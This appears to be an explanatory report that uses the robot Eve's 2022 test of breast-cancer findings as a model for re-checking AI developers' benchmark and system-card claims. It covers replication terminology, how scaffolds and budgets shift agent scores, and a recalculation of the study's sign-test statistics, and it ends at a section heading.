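# Re-running published results: the robot Eve's test of cancer findings as a template for checking AI developers' claims

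## What it means to re-run a published result

To re-run a published result is to test whether it holds without relying on the people who published it. Scientists usually call this replication. It matters when readers cannot check a finding themselves. A reader without a laboratory, for example, has to trust a cancer paper's report that a drug lowers the activity of some gene in breast cancer cells. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) described an attempt to check many such findings at once. Their software extracted short statements about drugs and genes from thousands of breast cancer papers, and two teams re-tested 74 of the statements with Eve, a laboratory robot.

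AI developers also publish results. They usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports how the model performed on tests of ability and safety. Often the developer has designed, run and scored those tests itself. For example, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the US developer Anthropic rates both models' hacking ability as equal to or better than that of the earlier Claude Mythos 5, based on "our internal evaluation suite". *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the launch of Mythos 5, noted that no independent evaluations of that model were available yet.

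### Why so few results get a second test

Scientists get little reward for replicating published work. Roper and colleagues give the usual reasons: replications are hard to fund and publish, and authors can react badly when somebody doubts their results. Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,630 researchers in more than 80 countries for *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*. About 83% thought replications were harder to fund than new studies, and 67% thought their institution would value a new study more. Forty-three percent had never tried to repeat another team's work, and a quarter of those who had tried did not plan to publish what they found. Only 7% of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough, though respondents on average rated themselves no more concerned about reproducibility than their peers.

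Some journals have refused replications as a matter of policy. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* recounts how the editor Eliot Smith rejected failed replications of a well-known study of precognition, stating, "This journal does not publish replication studies, whether successful or unsuccessful." Possible conflict with the original authors is another deterrent. *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology* describes a backlash in which critics called replicators bullies, ill-intentioned and unoriginal. In a survey reported in *Systematic reviewers' perspectives on replication of systematic reviews*, 35% of scientists who gather and weigh all the studies on a question shared the concern that a replication might create conflict with the first authors. Replicators may also lack the original authors' help. *Challenges for assessing replicability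 in preclinical cancer biology* reports that when a large project set out to repeat 193 cancer experiments, 32% of the original authors were unhelpful or never replied.

Whether anyone has replicated a result depends on what counts as replication. In the late 1980s the sociologists Mulkay and Gilbert interviewed biochemists, most of whom said they did not repeat other people's experiments, though all of them believed that others had repeated theirs. *The role of replication studies in ecology* recounts the interviews and the sociologists' explanation, which was that the biochemists had exact copies in mind when they talked about their own habits, but counted experiments that were much less similar when they talked about other people checking their work.

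### Repeatable, reproducible, robust

Metrology, the science of measurement, has formal definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. JCGM's international vocabulary for the field defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as one in which the same operators measure the same or a similar object again within a short time, using the same procedure and instruments in the same place. It defines a reproducibility condition as one with different places, operators and measuring systems, where the systems may follow different procedures. JCGM adds that a specification should list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

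JCGM's *measurement repeatability* defines repeatability as the precision of measurements under repeatability conditions, meaning how closely they agree with one another. Measurements can agree closely and still be inaccurate. For example, a bathroom scale that shows 70.1, 70.2 and 70.1 kilograms for a person who weighs 75 has good repeatability but is inaccurate.

Precision is a matter of degree, but Roper and colleagues wanted a yes-or-no answer for each statement, so they defined each term by an experimental outcome. Their experiments used two cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories keep growing from one original sample. They called a statement *repeatable* if one team, working in one cell line, found a statistically significant change in the gene's expression (roughly, its activity), meaning one not easily explained by chance. It was *reproducible* if the change also went in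 the direction reported in the original paper, in the cell line used there. It was *robust* if the direction matched in a different cell line. They knew of no existing definition of *robust* that was equally formal.

A statement can be repeatable in this sense even if Eve's results contradict the paper it came from. One of the 74 statements was that resveratrol, a plant compound, raises the expression of a gene named PTEN. In Eve's experiments, expression consistently fell, but Roper and colleagues still listed the statement as repeatable because the robot's results agreed with one another. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the study explained repeatable results as "replicable under identical conditions", which fits the everyday meaning of the word but doesn't make clear that the results can contradict the paper.

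Disciplines use these terms in contradictory ways, as the US National Academies acknowledged in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data with the same code and methods, and replicability as getting consistent results from a new study with new data. Roper and colleagues chose not to use these definitions because they thought them too oriented towards data analysis, and remarked that the National Academies' "replicability" is close to what counts as robust in the Eve study.

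The choice of definition has practical consequences for AI. Suppose a developer hands over the saved answers from a test, and an outsider scores them again and gets the same total. The result is reproducible by the National Academies' definition, but the outsider has checked only the scoring and has not learned whether the model would give such answers again. From here on, this report uses the three words as the Eve study does, and a re-run always involves a new test. Writers on AI usually apply "robust" to a system, whereas in the Eve study it describes a published finding. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), for example, defines robustness as the stability of a system's output when its inputs or surroundings vary.

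### What an AI score measures

The AI systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that take in text (the prompt) and produce more text in reply. They read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model by itself can only produce text, so to repair software, for example, it needs other software that passes it instructions, carries out its commands, shows it the results, stores a record of earlier steps and retries after errors. This other software is called the scaffold, or in many sources the harness, and a model working inside one is an agent. The tester also sets a budget of tokens, attempts, time and money that the model may use on a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, applies that rule.

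Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, shows how these pieces affect a score. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that each task comes with an instruction in English, a sealed-off computing environment and a set of hidden tests that act as the grader. On the leaderboard for version 2.1, for which a member of the Terminal-Bench team ran the tests, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 solved 78.9% of the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and 74.6% in Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 solved 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 leads by 3.6 points when both models run in Terminus 2, but Opus 4.8 leads by 0.7 points when it runs in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 runs in Terminus 2. A model's Terminal-Bench score is therefore meaningful only when the scaffold is named, and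 the research group Epoch AI accordingly reports results on the benchmark by combination of model and agent.

Other parts of the set-up also affect scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. A model's name may not be enough to identify the system tested, either. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and as Claude Fable 5, for general use, with filters that hand some requests to an older model.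 On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%, a difference that R&D World (2026) attributes to those handovers. An outsider who checked the Mythos figure with Fable would therefore get a lower number without either party having made a mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice among leading models. They cite Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, which were 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. Gorinova and colleagues cite a wider spread for Claude Opus 4.6 on a Terminal-Bench leaderboard, from 58.0% to 79.8%. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that nearly all such figures come from a single run of each combination of model and scaffold,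 so nobody can tell the scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

To separate the two, Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and then repeated some runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run unchanged. On a larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points. However, one scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above one of them with another model. Liu and Han's evidence is the better controlled, and it suggests that a gap of a few points between two scaffolds may be noise. A score still needs its scaffold stated beside it, since nobody can predict which combinations of model and scaffold will give unusual results. The 4.3-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8's results above may also be noise,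 because the leaderboard's margins of error for the two figures overlap.

### The Eve terms in AI testing

An AI score is repeatable if the same evaluator, running the same model with the same settings, gets about the same score again; an exact match is too much to expect. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. An evaluator therefore has to run the test several times and report a range, which is closer to how metrologists treat repeatability than to the Eve study's yes-or-no judgment.

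A developer's score is reproducible if a different evaluator gets it with the settings that the developer stated, and robust if a different evaluator still gets it after changing the prompts or the scaffold. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5, while the Terminal-Bench team measured 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, each with a margin of about 2 points either way. The Claude Code result agrees with Anthropic's within its margin, and the Terminus 2 result falls short. Whether each result tests reproducibility or robustness depends on the scaffold and settings used for the original 84.3%.

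The comparison with the Eve study is inexact in places. To test whether a statement was reproducible, Roper and colleagues kept the original cell line but used their own laboratory procedures, regardless of the procedures in the original paper. An AI re-run that follows all of a developer's stated settings is a stricter test. A test of robustness must also keep the same model, because a system card makes claims about one particular model, and testing a different one would leave those claims unchecked. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) instead defines a finding as robust if the same data lead to similar results under different models, versions or prompts. That definition suits political scientists, who use a model as an instrument for analysing something else.

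Roper and colleagues tested dozens of other people's findings on one robot, where each of the two teams followed its own version of closely related procedures. The question is how much of that method an outsider can use to check AI developers' claims when the developer controls the model and may not have published the prompts, the scaffold or the budget. The answer may differ by stage: choosing a claim and a set-up, recovering the missing details, getting access, running the test and judging the result.

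## How the Eve study was carried out

Whether the Eve study can serve as a template for checking AI developers' claims depends partly on how much of the work the machines did and how independent the two teams were of each other. People made choices and did manual work at several points.

### Eve's earlier work

Eve is a set of standard laboratory instruments linked by robot arms and control software. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report that Ross King's group, then at Aberystwyth University in Wales, put Eve into service in early 2009. It was the group's second "robot scientist", a system that forms a hypothesis, designs and runs an experiment to test it, interprets the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop. The first robot scientist, Adam, formed 20 hypotheses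 about which yeast genes produce particular enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Eve with establishing the basic design of today's "self-driving laboratories", which use the results of each set of experiments to determine the next.

The group built Eve for early drug screening, the search for chemical compounds that act on a disease target. Drug companies usually test every compound in a large collection, but Eve could test fewer, as Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015) described in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*. Eve tested a random part of the collection, re-tested the promising compounds at several concentrations, then fitted a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure. It used the model to pick the next batch, favouring compounds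 with high predicted activity or high uncertainty, and updated the model with the new results. In a simulation based on real results for 14,400 compounds and one malaria target, it was cheapest to stop after testing between a third and a half of the compounds. To find compounds that would harm a parasite but not the patient, the researchers engineered yeast strains that depended on either the parasite's or the human version of an enzyme, and looked for compounds that slowed only the strains with the parasite's version. One such compound was TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. It halved the activity of a malaria parasite's enzyme at a concentration of 0.16 micromolar, but took more than 165 micromolar to do the same to the human enzyme. Tiukova, Brunnsåker and colleagues (2024), in *Genesis*, consider Eve's most significant finding to be that triclosan, an antimicrobial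 common in toothpaste, inhibits the same enzyme in two malaria parasites.

In the 2022 study, Roper and colleagues used Eve as ordinary laboratory automation. They took their hypotheses directly from the literature and did not need to revise them in light of the results, so they did not run the closed loop, in which Eve chooses experiments. The study used machine learning only for text mining.

### From 12,260 papers to 35,925 index cards

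The text mining grew out of Big Mechanism, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA funded software to extract cause-and-effect relations from cancer papers and assemble them into models. For the Eve study, Roper and colleagues searched the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online archive of biomedical papers, for breast cancer terms and the names of breast cancer cell lines, and collected 12,260 full papers. They then looked for one kind of finding, a drug's effect on the expression of a gene, because such findings matter medically and they expected Eve to be able to test them.

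The software first marked the names of drugs, genes and proteins in each paper. A machine-learning program called EventMine then searched for "events". *Using uncertainty to link and rank evidence from biomedical literature* (Zerva, Batista-Navarro and colleagues, 2017) explains that an event centres on a trigger, a word or phrase that signals that something happens, and has one or more arguments, the things involved. An argument can itself be an event. In the invented sentence "Resveratrol increased PTEN expression", the word "expression" is the trigger of one event, and its argument is the gene PTEN. "Increased" is the trigger of another event, whose arguments are resveratrol (the cause) and the expression of PTEN (the thing affected). Together the two events give a statement that a laboratory can test.

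Programs of this kind made many mistakes at the time. Zerva and colleagues reported F-scores above 0.55 for the best systems, with a maximum of 0.76 for some types of event. An F-score combines the share of extracted events that are correct with the share of real events that the software finds, and a perfect score is 1. Authors may also mention an effect only as a guess, a hypothesis or something still under investigation, and a program that looks only for triggers and arguments will still extract it. In one collection of abstracts that experts had annotated by hand, about 8% of nearly 37,000 events were uncertain by Zerva and colleagues' definition. Roper and colleagues list no filter for hedged wording.

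The software stored each statement as an "index card", a small structured file that other programs can process. A card holds the interaction, the evidence for it, an identifier for the paper, the submitter and some metadata. The name comes from Big Mechanism, which MITRE, a US research organisation, evaluated. An early version of the card listed the two participants, the type of interaction, whether the paper reports that the interaction does or does not occur, and at least one supporting passage about the paper's own experiments (MITRE, 2018). Roper and colleagues obtained about 35,925 cards from the 12,260 papers.

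### How accurate the cards were

Big Mechanism's own tests suggest that machine-made cards need checking. MITRE gave four teams a week to process 1,000 papers on cell signalling, the chemical messages that control a cell's behaviour. Fewer than half of each team's cards described a unique interaction from a paper's own results. Many of the others repeated an earlier card or came from a passage about background or methods. Of the cards MITRE scored, 23% to 63% were correct, depending on the team. Eight scientists who did the same task by hand averaged 85%.

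The Eve study's text mining seems to have done better, perhaps because it looked for a simpler kind of finding. Roper and colleagues read the original papers behind the 43 statements they had found repeatable. They could not find four of the statements in the papers, and for a fifth the software had the direction of the effect wrong.

That check had two weaknesses. It covered only the 43 repeatable statements, so nobody knows how many of the other 31 the software misread. A card could also match a paper's words while leaving out something a replicator would want to know. According to notes in the study's results table, two of the papers had described the decrease in expression as "not significant", and another was a review. The statement that the plant compound hesperidin raises the expression of the gene p53 came from a paper referring to someone else's work on a different type of cell.

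The cards were also unreliable about cell lines. Papers often name the cell line far from the sentence that reports the effect, and the software only searched each paper for the names of the study's two lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. Human readers had to work out which cells each statement referred to. They found that 19 of the 43 statements referred to experiments in MCF7 and four to experiments in MDA-MB-231. The researchers needed this information to separate reproducible statements from robust ones, because the distinction depends on which cells the original experiments used.

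### Choosing the 74 statements

Roper and colleagues lacked the resources to test all 35,925 statements, so they kept only those about the expression of genes that appear in either of two computer models of breast cancer. One model covers signalling through RAS, a family of proteins that pass on growth signals, and the other covers signalling through ESR1, the gene for an oestrogen receptor. They also had to be able to buy the drug at a reasonable price and without a long wait.

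| Filter | Statements that pass it |
|---|---|
| Describes gene expression | 9,393 |
| Names a gene or protein in either cancer model | 9,413 |
| Involves a compound known to be on sale | 2,172 |
| Links both the protein and the chemical to a database entry | 1,999 |

The table gives the number of statements that pass each filter by itself, so the groups overlap. The filter on the last line deals with ambiguous names. Biologists often use several names for one protein, or one name for several proteins, and a link to a standard database shows which protein a statement refers to.

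In the last stage, the researchers manually selected cancer drugs, including some still under investigation, and common dietary supplements, favouring cheaper compounds. This left 74 statements about 36 genes. Thirteen of the statements concern curcumin, a compound from turmeric whose pharmacology Roper and colleagues call "complex and controversial". The University of Cambridge's announcement gives the number of papers as 74, but the study's list identifies only 64, since some papers supplied two or three statements. Because the researchers selected for medical interest, price and availability, the 74 statements are not a random sample of the 35,925, let alone of cancer biology.

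### Testing the statements in cells

To test a statement, the teams exposed living cancer cells to the drug and measured the expression of the gene. They used two human breast cancer cell lines that differ in their receptors, the proteins through which cells respond to hormones and other signals. MCF7, the most studied breast cancer line, has oestrogen receptors. MDA-MB-231 is "triple negative", meaning it lacks oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and the growth-related protein HER2. Fulvestrant, for example, works by breaking down the oestrogen receptor, so one would expect it to change gene expression in MCF7 but not in MDA-MB-231.

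The experiments used plastic plates with 384 small wells. An acoustic dispenser, which moves liquid without touching it, put each compound into four wells. Other dispensers then added about 90,000 cells to each well, giving a drug concentration of 10 micromolar. After 24 hours, Eve's liquid handlers removed the growth medium from three of the four wells, washed the cells and added a fluid that breaks cells open to release their contents, including RNA. The teams pooled this material and froze it at −80 °C for later measurement. To check whether the drug was killing the cells, they added a cell-counting kit to the fourth well and measured how much light the well absorbed.

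A cell copies a gene into RNA when it uses the gene, so the amount of that RNA indicates how active the gene is. The teams measured the RNA by real-time PCR, which converts RNA into DNA and then repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of the DNA. Under ideal conditions, the number of copies doubles with every cycle of heating and cooling. A fluorescent probe makes the sample glow more brightly as the copies build up, and the instrument records the threshold cycle (CT), the cycle at which the glow passes a set threshold. A sample that starts with less RNA needs more cycles to reach the threshold, so a higher CT means lower expression, and each extra cycle means half as much RNA at the start.

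### Calculating the change in expression

The CT of the gene under test, known as the target gene, cannot show the drug's effect by itself, because it also depends on how much cell material went into the well. Both teams corrected for this by measuring a second gene, GusB, as a control. They needed a gene whose expression the drug would leave unchanged, so that any difference in GusB between two samples would reflect the amount of material. The calculation, called the comparative CT or ΔΔCT method, uses two subtractions:

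- ΔCT = CT of the target gene − CT of GusB
- ΔΔCT = ΔCT of the treated cells − ΔCT of the reference cells
- Expression relative to the reference = 2 to the power of −ΔΔCT

The reference is normally a sample of cells that did not receive the drug. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Sample | CT of target gene | CT of GusB | ΔCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 25.0 | 22.0 | 3.0 |
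| Treated cells | 27.5 | 22.5 | 5.0 |

Here ΔΔCT is 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0. Two raised to the power of −2 is 0.25, so the drug has cut the gene's expression to a quarter of its normal level. The target gene's own CT rose by 2.5 cycles, which alone would have suggested a fall to about 18%. But the CT of GusB also rose by half a cycle, because the treated sample contained less material, and the calculation subtracts that half cycle.

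The correction fails if the drug affects GusB. Suppose a drug halved the expression of GusB and did not affect the target gene. The CT of GusB would rise by one cycle, ΔΔCT would be −1, and the target gene's expression would appear to have doubled. This false result could be consistent and statistically significant, and repeating the experiment with the same control gene would not reveal the mistake.

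To confirm a statement, the researchers needed only evidence that the change went in the stated direction and was not due to chance. Each team pooled the data from three repeat experiments and ran statistical tests on them.

### Two teams with one robot

The two teams worked months apart, but in the same laboratory and with the same robot. The published versions of their protocols are nearly identical, with the same drug concentration, cell density, exposure time, PCR kit, control gene and PCR temperatures. Only Team 2's version says that the cells were kept at 37 °C in 5% carbon dioxide and that the robot washed them three times, but Team 1 may have done the same.

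If the two teams agree, the result has held up with different people at a different time. Their agreement is much weaker evidence against errors that both teams could have made, such as relying on GusB when a drug affected it. Cell lines are another possible source of shared error. They change genetically as laboratories grow them, and Roper and colleagues acknowledge that their MCF7 and MDA-MB-231 cells may have differed significantly from cells of the same name in the original papers. King argues that in automated science generally, agreement between methods that fail in different ways is stronger evidence than repeated agreement from one automated pipeline.

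When the teams' results disagreed, the study's design cannot separate the effect of who did the experiment from the effect of when it was done, because the teams worked months apart and the cells or reagents may have changed in between. King said in Cambridge's announcement that the most important difference the researchers found was that "it matters who does the experiment", which would be striking given that a robot did most of the handling.

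Roper and colleagues bought their cells and compounds from commercial suppliers and used their own procedure, which made the study more independent of the laboratories whose findings it tested.

### What people did by hand

Roper and colleagues call their experiments semi-automated and attribute this to the limits of Eve's hardware and software. Their account mentions the following manual work:

- checking which compounds were cancer drugs or dietary supplements, and choosing the cheaper ones
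- ordering the compounds individually
- adding the reagents that make each PCR reaction specific to one gene
- reading the source papers to check the text mining and identify the cell lines

Williams and colleagues reported that in the 2015 drug-screening work, people had to maintain Eve, restock it and start some of the programs by hand.

The robot's main contribution was accurate and consistent handling of liquids. Roper and colleagues point out that people would probably make mistakes when filling 384-well plates with complex layouts. But King notes that a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense a different amount because of a blockage, evaporation or drifting calibration, so a complete record must include what the robot did as well as what the protocol specified. He adds that automation does not remove bias from the choice of samples, the definition of the outcome or the analysis.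 In the Eve study, people made all of those choices.

### Why every statement got the same test

Roper and colleagues used one standard procedure because, they argue, nobody could yet automate close copies of the full range of original experiments.

Published methods are often incomplete, which is one obstacle to repeating experiments. King gives the example of a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight at 30 °C". Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and the shaking could be at 20 revolutions a minute or 400. These differences can change the state of the cells and therefore the result.

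Similarly, the Eve study's methods section does not describe the reference sample that the teams used, which the ΔΔCT method requires. Team 2 wrote in its protocol that it did not calculate the starting amount of RNA because "we were not comparing between test and control experiments". Anyone who wanted to re-run the study exactly would have to ask Roper and colleagues what they compared the treated cells with.

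Even a complete protocol would not have been enough, because text-mining software in 2022 could not extract the details a robot would need, as its trouble with cell lines shows. Eve also could not have carried out all the procedures, because cancer biologists measure the effects of drugs in many ways and Eve was set up for one of them.

A standard procedure let the teams test dozens of statements without designing a new experiment for each, and compare the results. But Eve sometimes measured a different quantity from the one reported in the original paper. Some papers, for example, report a change in the amount of a protein, whereas Eve measured RNA. Roper and colleagues assumed that the two rise and fall together, and they list this assumption among the possible reasons why a statement was not confirmed. Using a single drug concentration was another limitation. One source paper reported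 that resveratrol can raise or lower the expression of a gene called TXNIP, depending on the concentration, so a test at 10 micromolar alone cannot check the whole finding.

Some of these obstacles have become smaller since 2022, at least in chemistry. King describes a 2026 system, Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents, that extracts procedures for chemical reactions from the literature and translates them into a formal language for laboratory robots. It identifies steps that the equipment cannot perform, revises the procedure and submits it for a physical run. Even in a formal language, an instruction such as "mix" could mean stirring on one laboratory's machine and shaking on another's. The software also cannot extract details that the original paper left out.

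## What the Eve study found and how far its numbers hold

Roper and colleagues found 43 of the 74 statements repeatable and 22 reproducible or robust. Six of the 22 were reproducible. In four others, the original experiment used MCF7 and Eve confirmed the effect in MDA-MB-231, which Roper and colleagues call minor robustness. In the remaining twelve, the original experiment used neither cell line, which they call major robustness.

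The total of 22 includes one statement twice. Roper and colleagues list the effect of the drug SAHA on the gene CCND1 both as reproducible and as a case of minor robustness, so Eve confirmed 21 different statements.

### The clearest confirmation and the clearest reversal

SAHA, a cancer drug also known as vorinostat, reportedly lowers the expression of CCND1, the gene for cyclin D1, a protein that helps cells divide. Both teams measured a significant fall in both cell lines. This is the only confirmed statement with significant support from both teams. The effect also seems to extend beyond breast cancer, since *Negative effect of cyclin D1 overexpression on recurrence-free survival* reports that SAHA reduced cyclin D1 in three lines of lung cancer cells.

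The clearest contradiction of a paper in its own cell line concerns resveratrol's effect on PTEN, a gene that helps to suppress tumours. The source paper reported that resveratrol raised PTEN expression in MCF7 cells, but Team 2 found that it lowered expression in both MCF7 and MDA-MB-231 cells. Team 1 had no significant result in either line. The review *Integrin αvβ3 in the Mediating Effects of Dihydrotestosterone and Resveratrol* also describes resveratrol as raising PTEN expression in breast cancer cell lines. Roper and colleagues write that their result does not invalidate the original one but raises questions about its reproducibility, and that a drop in PTEN could be a clinical concern. In both cell lines, both teams also contradicted the statement that etoposide, a chemotherapy drug, raises p53 expression. That reversal is harder to interpret because the source paper described a variant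 form of the p53 gene's product.

### "Less than one-third" of what?

The University of Cambridge announced that less than one-third of 74 papers "were found to be reproducible". *Reproducibility investigated by Robot Scientist Eve*, from Chalmers, the Swedish university where King also works, gives the same fraction. *Robot Scientist 'Eve' Illuminates Reproducibility in Breast Cancer Research*, from WASP, a Swedish programme that helped to fund the study, has the heading "One third of the results found fully reproducible". By the study's own definition, only six of the 74 statements (8%) were reproducible. Each statement is a single finding, about one sentence long, and may not be the main result of its paper.

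Neither 8% nor 30% measures how often this literature fails. The researchers identified the original cell line only for the 43 repeatable statements, so nobody knows how many of the other 31 statements Eve could have reproduced in the study's sense. Nineteen of the 43 came from experiments in one or both of Eve's cell lines. Eve confirmed six of those 19 in a line the original experiment had used and contradicted three.

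The last two counts and the recalculated figures in the rest of this section are this reference's own, based on the study's published table of repeatable results. All 74 statements break down by outcome as follows.

| Outcome in Eve's experiments | Statements |
|---|---|
| Significant change in the published direction, counted as reproducible or robust | 21 |
| Significant change in the published direction, but not counted | 1 |
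| Significant change in the opposite direction | 13 |
| Significant change, but no clear match or mismatch | 2 |
| Significant change, but human readers recorded no published direction | 6 |
| No significant change | 31 |

The uncounted match is the statement that pterostilbene, a relative of resveratrol, lowers ESR1 expression. According to a note in the table, the original experiment used MCF7 cells "with constructs", meaning added genetic material, which may be why Roper and colleagues left it out. In one of the two unclear cases, quercetin, a plant compound, lowered the expression of a gene in MCF7 and raised it in MDA-MB-231. The other is the resveratrol statement whose source paper reported both directions, depending on concentration. The table leaves the published direction blank for six statements, although the text reports only four that the readers could not find.

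The 13 reversals and the 31 statements for which Eve found no significant change are different kinds of result, though the press summaries group them together. In a reversal, Eve's measurements conflict with the paper. When Eve found no significant change, the drug may have had no effect, or the teams may have had too few measurements to detect one. Roper and colleagues published no figures for the 31 statements, so readers cannot tell which explanation applies.

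### How the sign test works

To decide whether a change was significant, Roper and colleagues used a sign test. It ignores the size of each change and counts only how many measurements went up and how many went down. If the drug has no effect, the two directions are equally likely, as with tosses of a fair coin. The probability that exactly *k* of *n* measurements go one way is then

C(*n*, *k*) / 2^*n*

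where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To calculate it, one therefore has to add the probabilities of all the more lopsided splits to that of the observed split.

Roper and colleagues appear not to have added the probabilities of more extreme splits when calculating their p-values. All 53 p-values in their table match the probability of one exact split. For example, their p-value for the statement that caffeic acid raises the expression of p53 is 0.0439, which is 45/1024, the probability that exactly two of ten measurements go down. Adding the probabilities that only one goes down (10/1024) and that none do (1/1024) gives 56/1024, or 0.0547, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

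That sum covers only one direction. Roper and colleagues called a statement repeatable whether expression rose or fell, so a test of repeatability should count extreme splits in both directions, which doubles the p-value to 0.109. A statement with all five measurements in the same direction has a published p-value of 0.031 and a two-sided value of 0.0625.

The paper's description of its statistics is also inconsistent. The results section names the sign test as the test of significance. According to the methods section, the sign test was used for the direction of the change, and significance was tested with a two-tailed t-test, which compares the average size of a change with the scatter of the measurements. The p-values in the table are the kind of fractions a sign test produces, and the study gives no t-test results.

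A more serious problem is that the sign test assumes independent measurements, like coin tosses, and these may not be independent. Both teams describe pooling data from three repeat experiments. If each experiment counted as one measurement, three that agreed would give a one-sided p-value of 1/8, which is far from significant. Yet the published p-values imply as many as 18 measurements for one result. Roper and colleagues do not explain how they reached their totals, but each team divided the material from its treated cells among four wells for the PCR, so the totals may include several readings of the same cell extract. If that extract happened to be unusual, all of its readings would tend to go the same way, and the sign test would count one accident as several pieces of evidence.

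### Four chances per statement

With two teams and two cell lines, a statement could have up to four tests, and one significant result was enough for it to count as repeatable. Suppose that no drug affected any gene, that each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, and that the tests were independent. With four tests per statement, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5%, so about 14 of the 74 statements would count as repeatable by chance.

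The actual false-positive rate for each test depends on the number of measurements, because a sign test can produce only certain p-values. Under the exact-split rule that the table implies, the rate is 1.6% with seven measurements and 10.9% with ten. It averages a little over 5% across five to twelve measurements, so 14 is a reasonable rough figure.

Since 43 is well above 14, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the list, provided the measurements were independent. But chance probably accounts for some of the statements, and the table doesn't show which ones. A stricter method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of the four tests has to reach 0.0125.

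| Rule for significance | Repeatable | Reproducible or robust |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 43 | 21 |
| Full sign test, one direction | 42 | 20 |
| Full sign test, both directions | 36 | 16 |
| Both directions, corrected for four tests | 24 | 11 |

SAHA's effect on CCND1 passes every rule in the table. So does resveratrol's effect on PTEN, though it is in the opposite direction to the published one. Four of the six reproducible statements pass the strictest rule. The other two are the claims that curcumin lowers the expression of CTNNB1, a gene involved in how cells stick together, and that 4OHT, the active form of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, lowers the expression of ESR1.

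Agreement between the teams would be a better safeguard than a lower threshold, but only two of the 43 statements have significant results from both. One is the SAHA statement. The other is about etoposide and p53, and both teams' results contradicted it. In total, Team 1 has significant results for nine statements and Team 2 for 36. The teams never reported significant changes in opposite directions in the same cell line. However, the table uses a dash where it gives no p-value, which could mean that a team found nothing or did not run the test. Team 1 may therefore have tested fewer statements or made fewer measurements of each.

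### Matching the published direction by chance

A significant change confirms a statement only if it goes in the published direction, which could happen by chance. Of the 43 repeatable statements, 35 have a clear published direction and a clear result from Eve. Eve's results agreed with the paper on 22 of these (63%) and disagreed on 13. If Eve's results were unrelated to the literature, one might expect about half, or 17.5, to match. Coin tosses would give 22 or more matches about 9% of the time.

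Half is slightly too low a benchmark for chance agreement, because falls were more common than rises both in the papers (22 of 35) and in Eve's results (23 of 35). Pairing the two sets of directions at random would give about 19 matches on average, and 22 or more about 22% of the time. Several of the 35 statements also share a drug or a gene, so they are not all independent. Together, the directions are only weak evidence that Eve's measurements agree with the literature, although individual results such as SAHA's may still be sound.

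Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans had already made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019). Rzhetsky was also a co-author of the Eve study. They compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the expression of a gene with LINCS L1000, a large set of gene expression measurements that robots had made for other purposes. To find how much agreement to expect by chance, they shuffled the robots' results among the claims 100,000 times. The real results matched the published direction 55.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the shuffled ones. For effects that held up across different cell lines, doses and durations, the match was 60.4%, close to Eve's 63%.

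With so many claims, Danchev and colleagues could show that published claims match the robots' data more often than chance, which the Eve study's 35 cases are too few to show. They also found more matches among claims with wider support. Among effects that held up across conditions, claims backed by about seven papers on average matched 45.5% more often than chance, and claims that mostly rested on a single paper matched 19% more often. A claim that didn't match may still be true, because the robots' data contain errors too, and Danchev and colleagues tested whether a broad claim holds without repeating any of the original experiments.

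### A tilt towards lower expression

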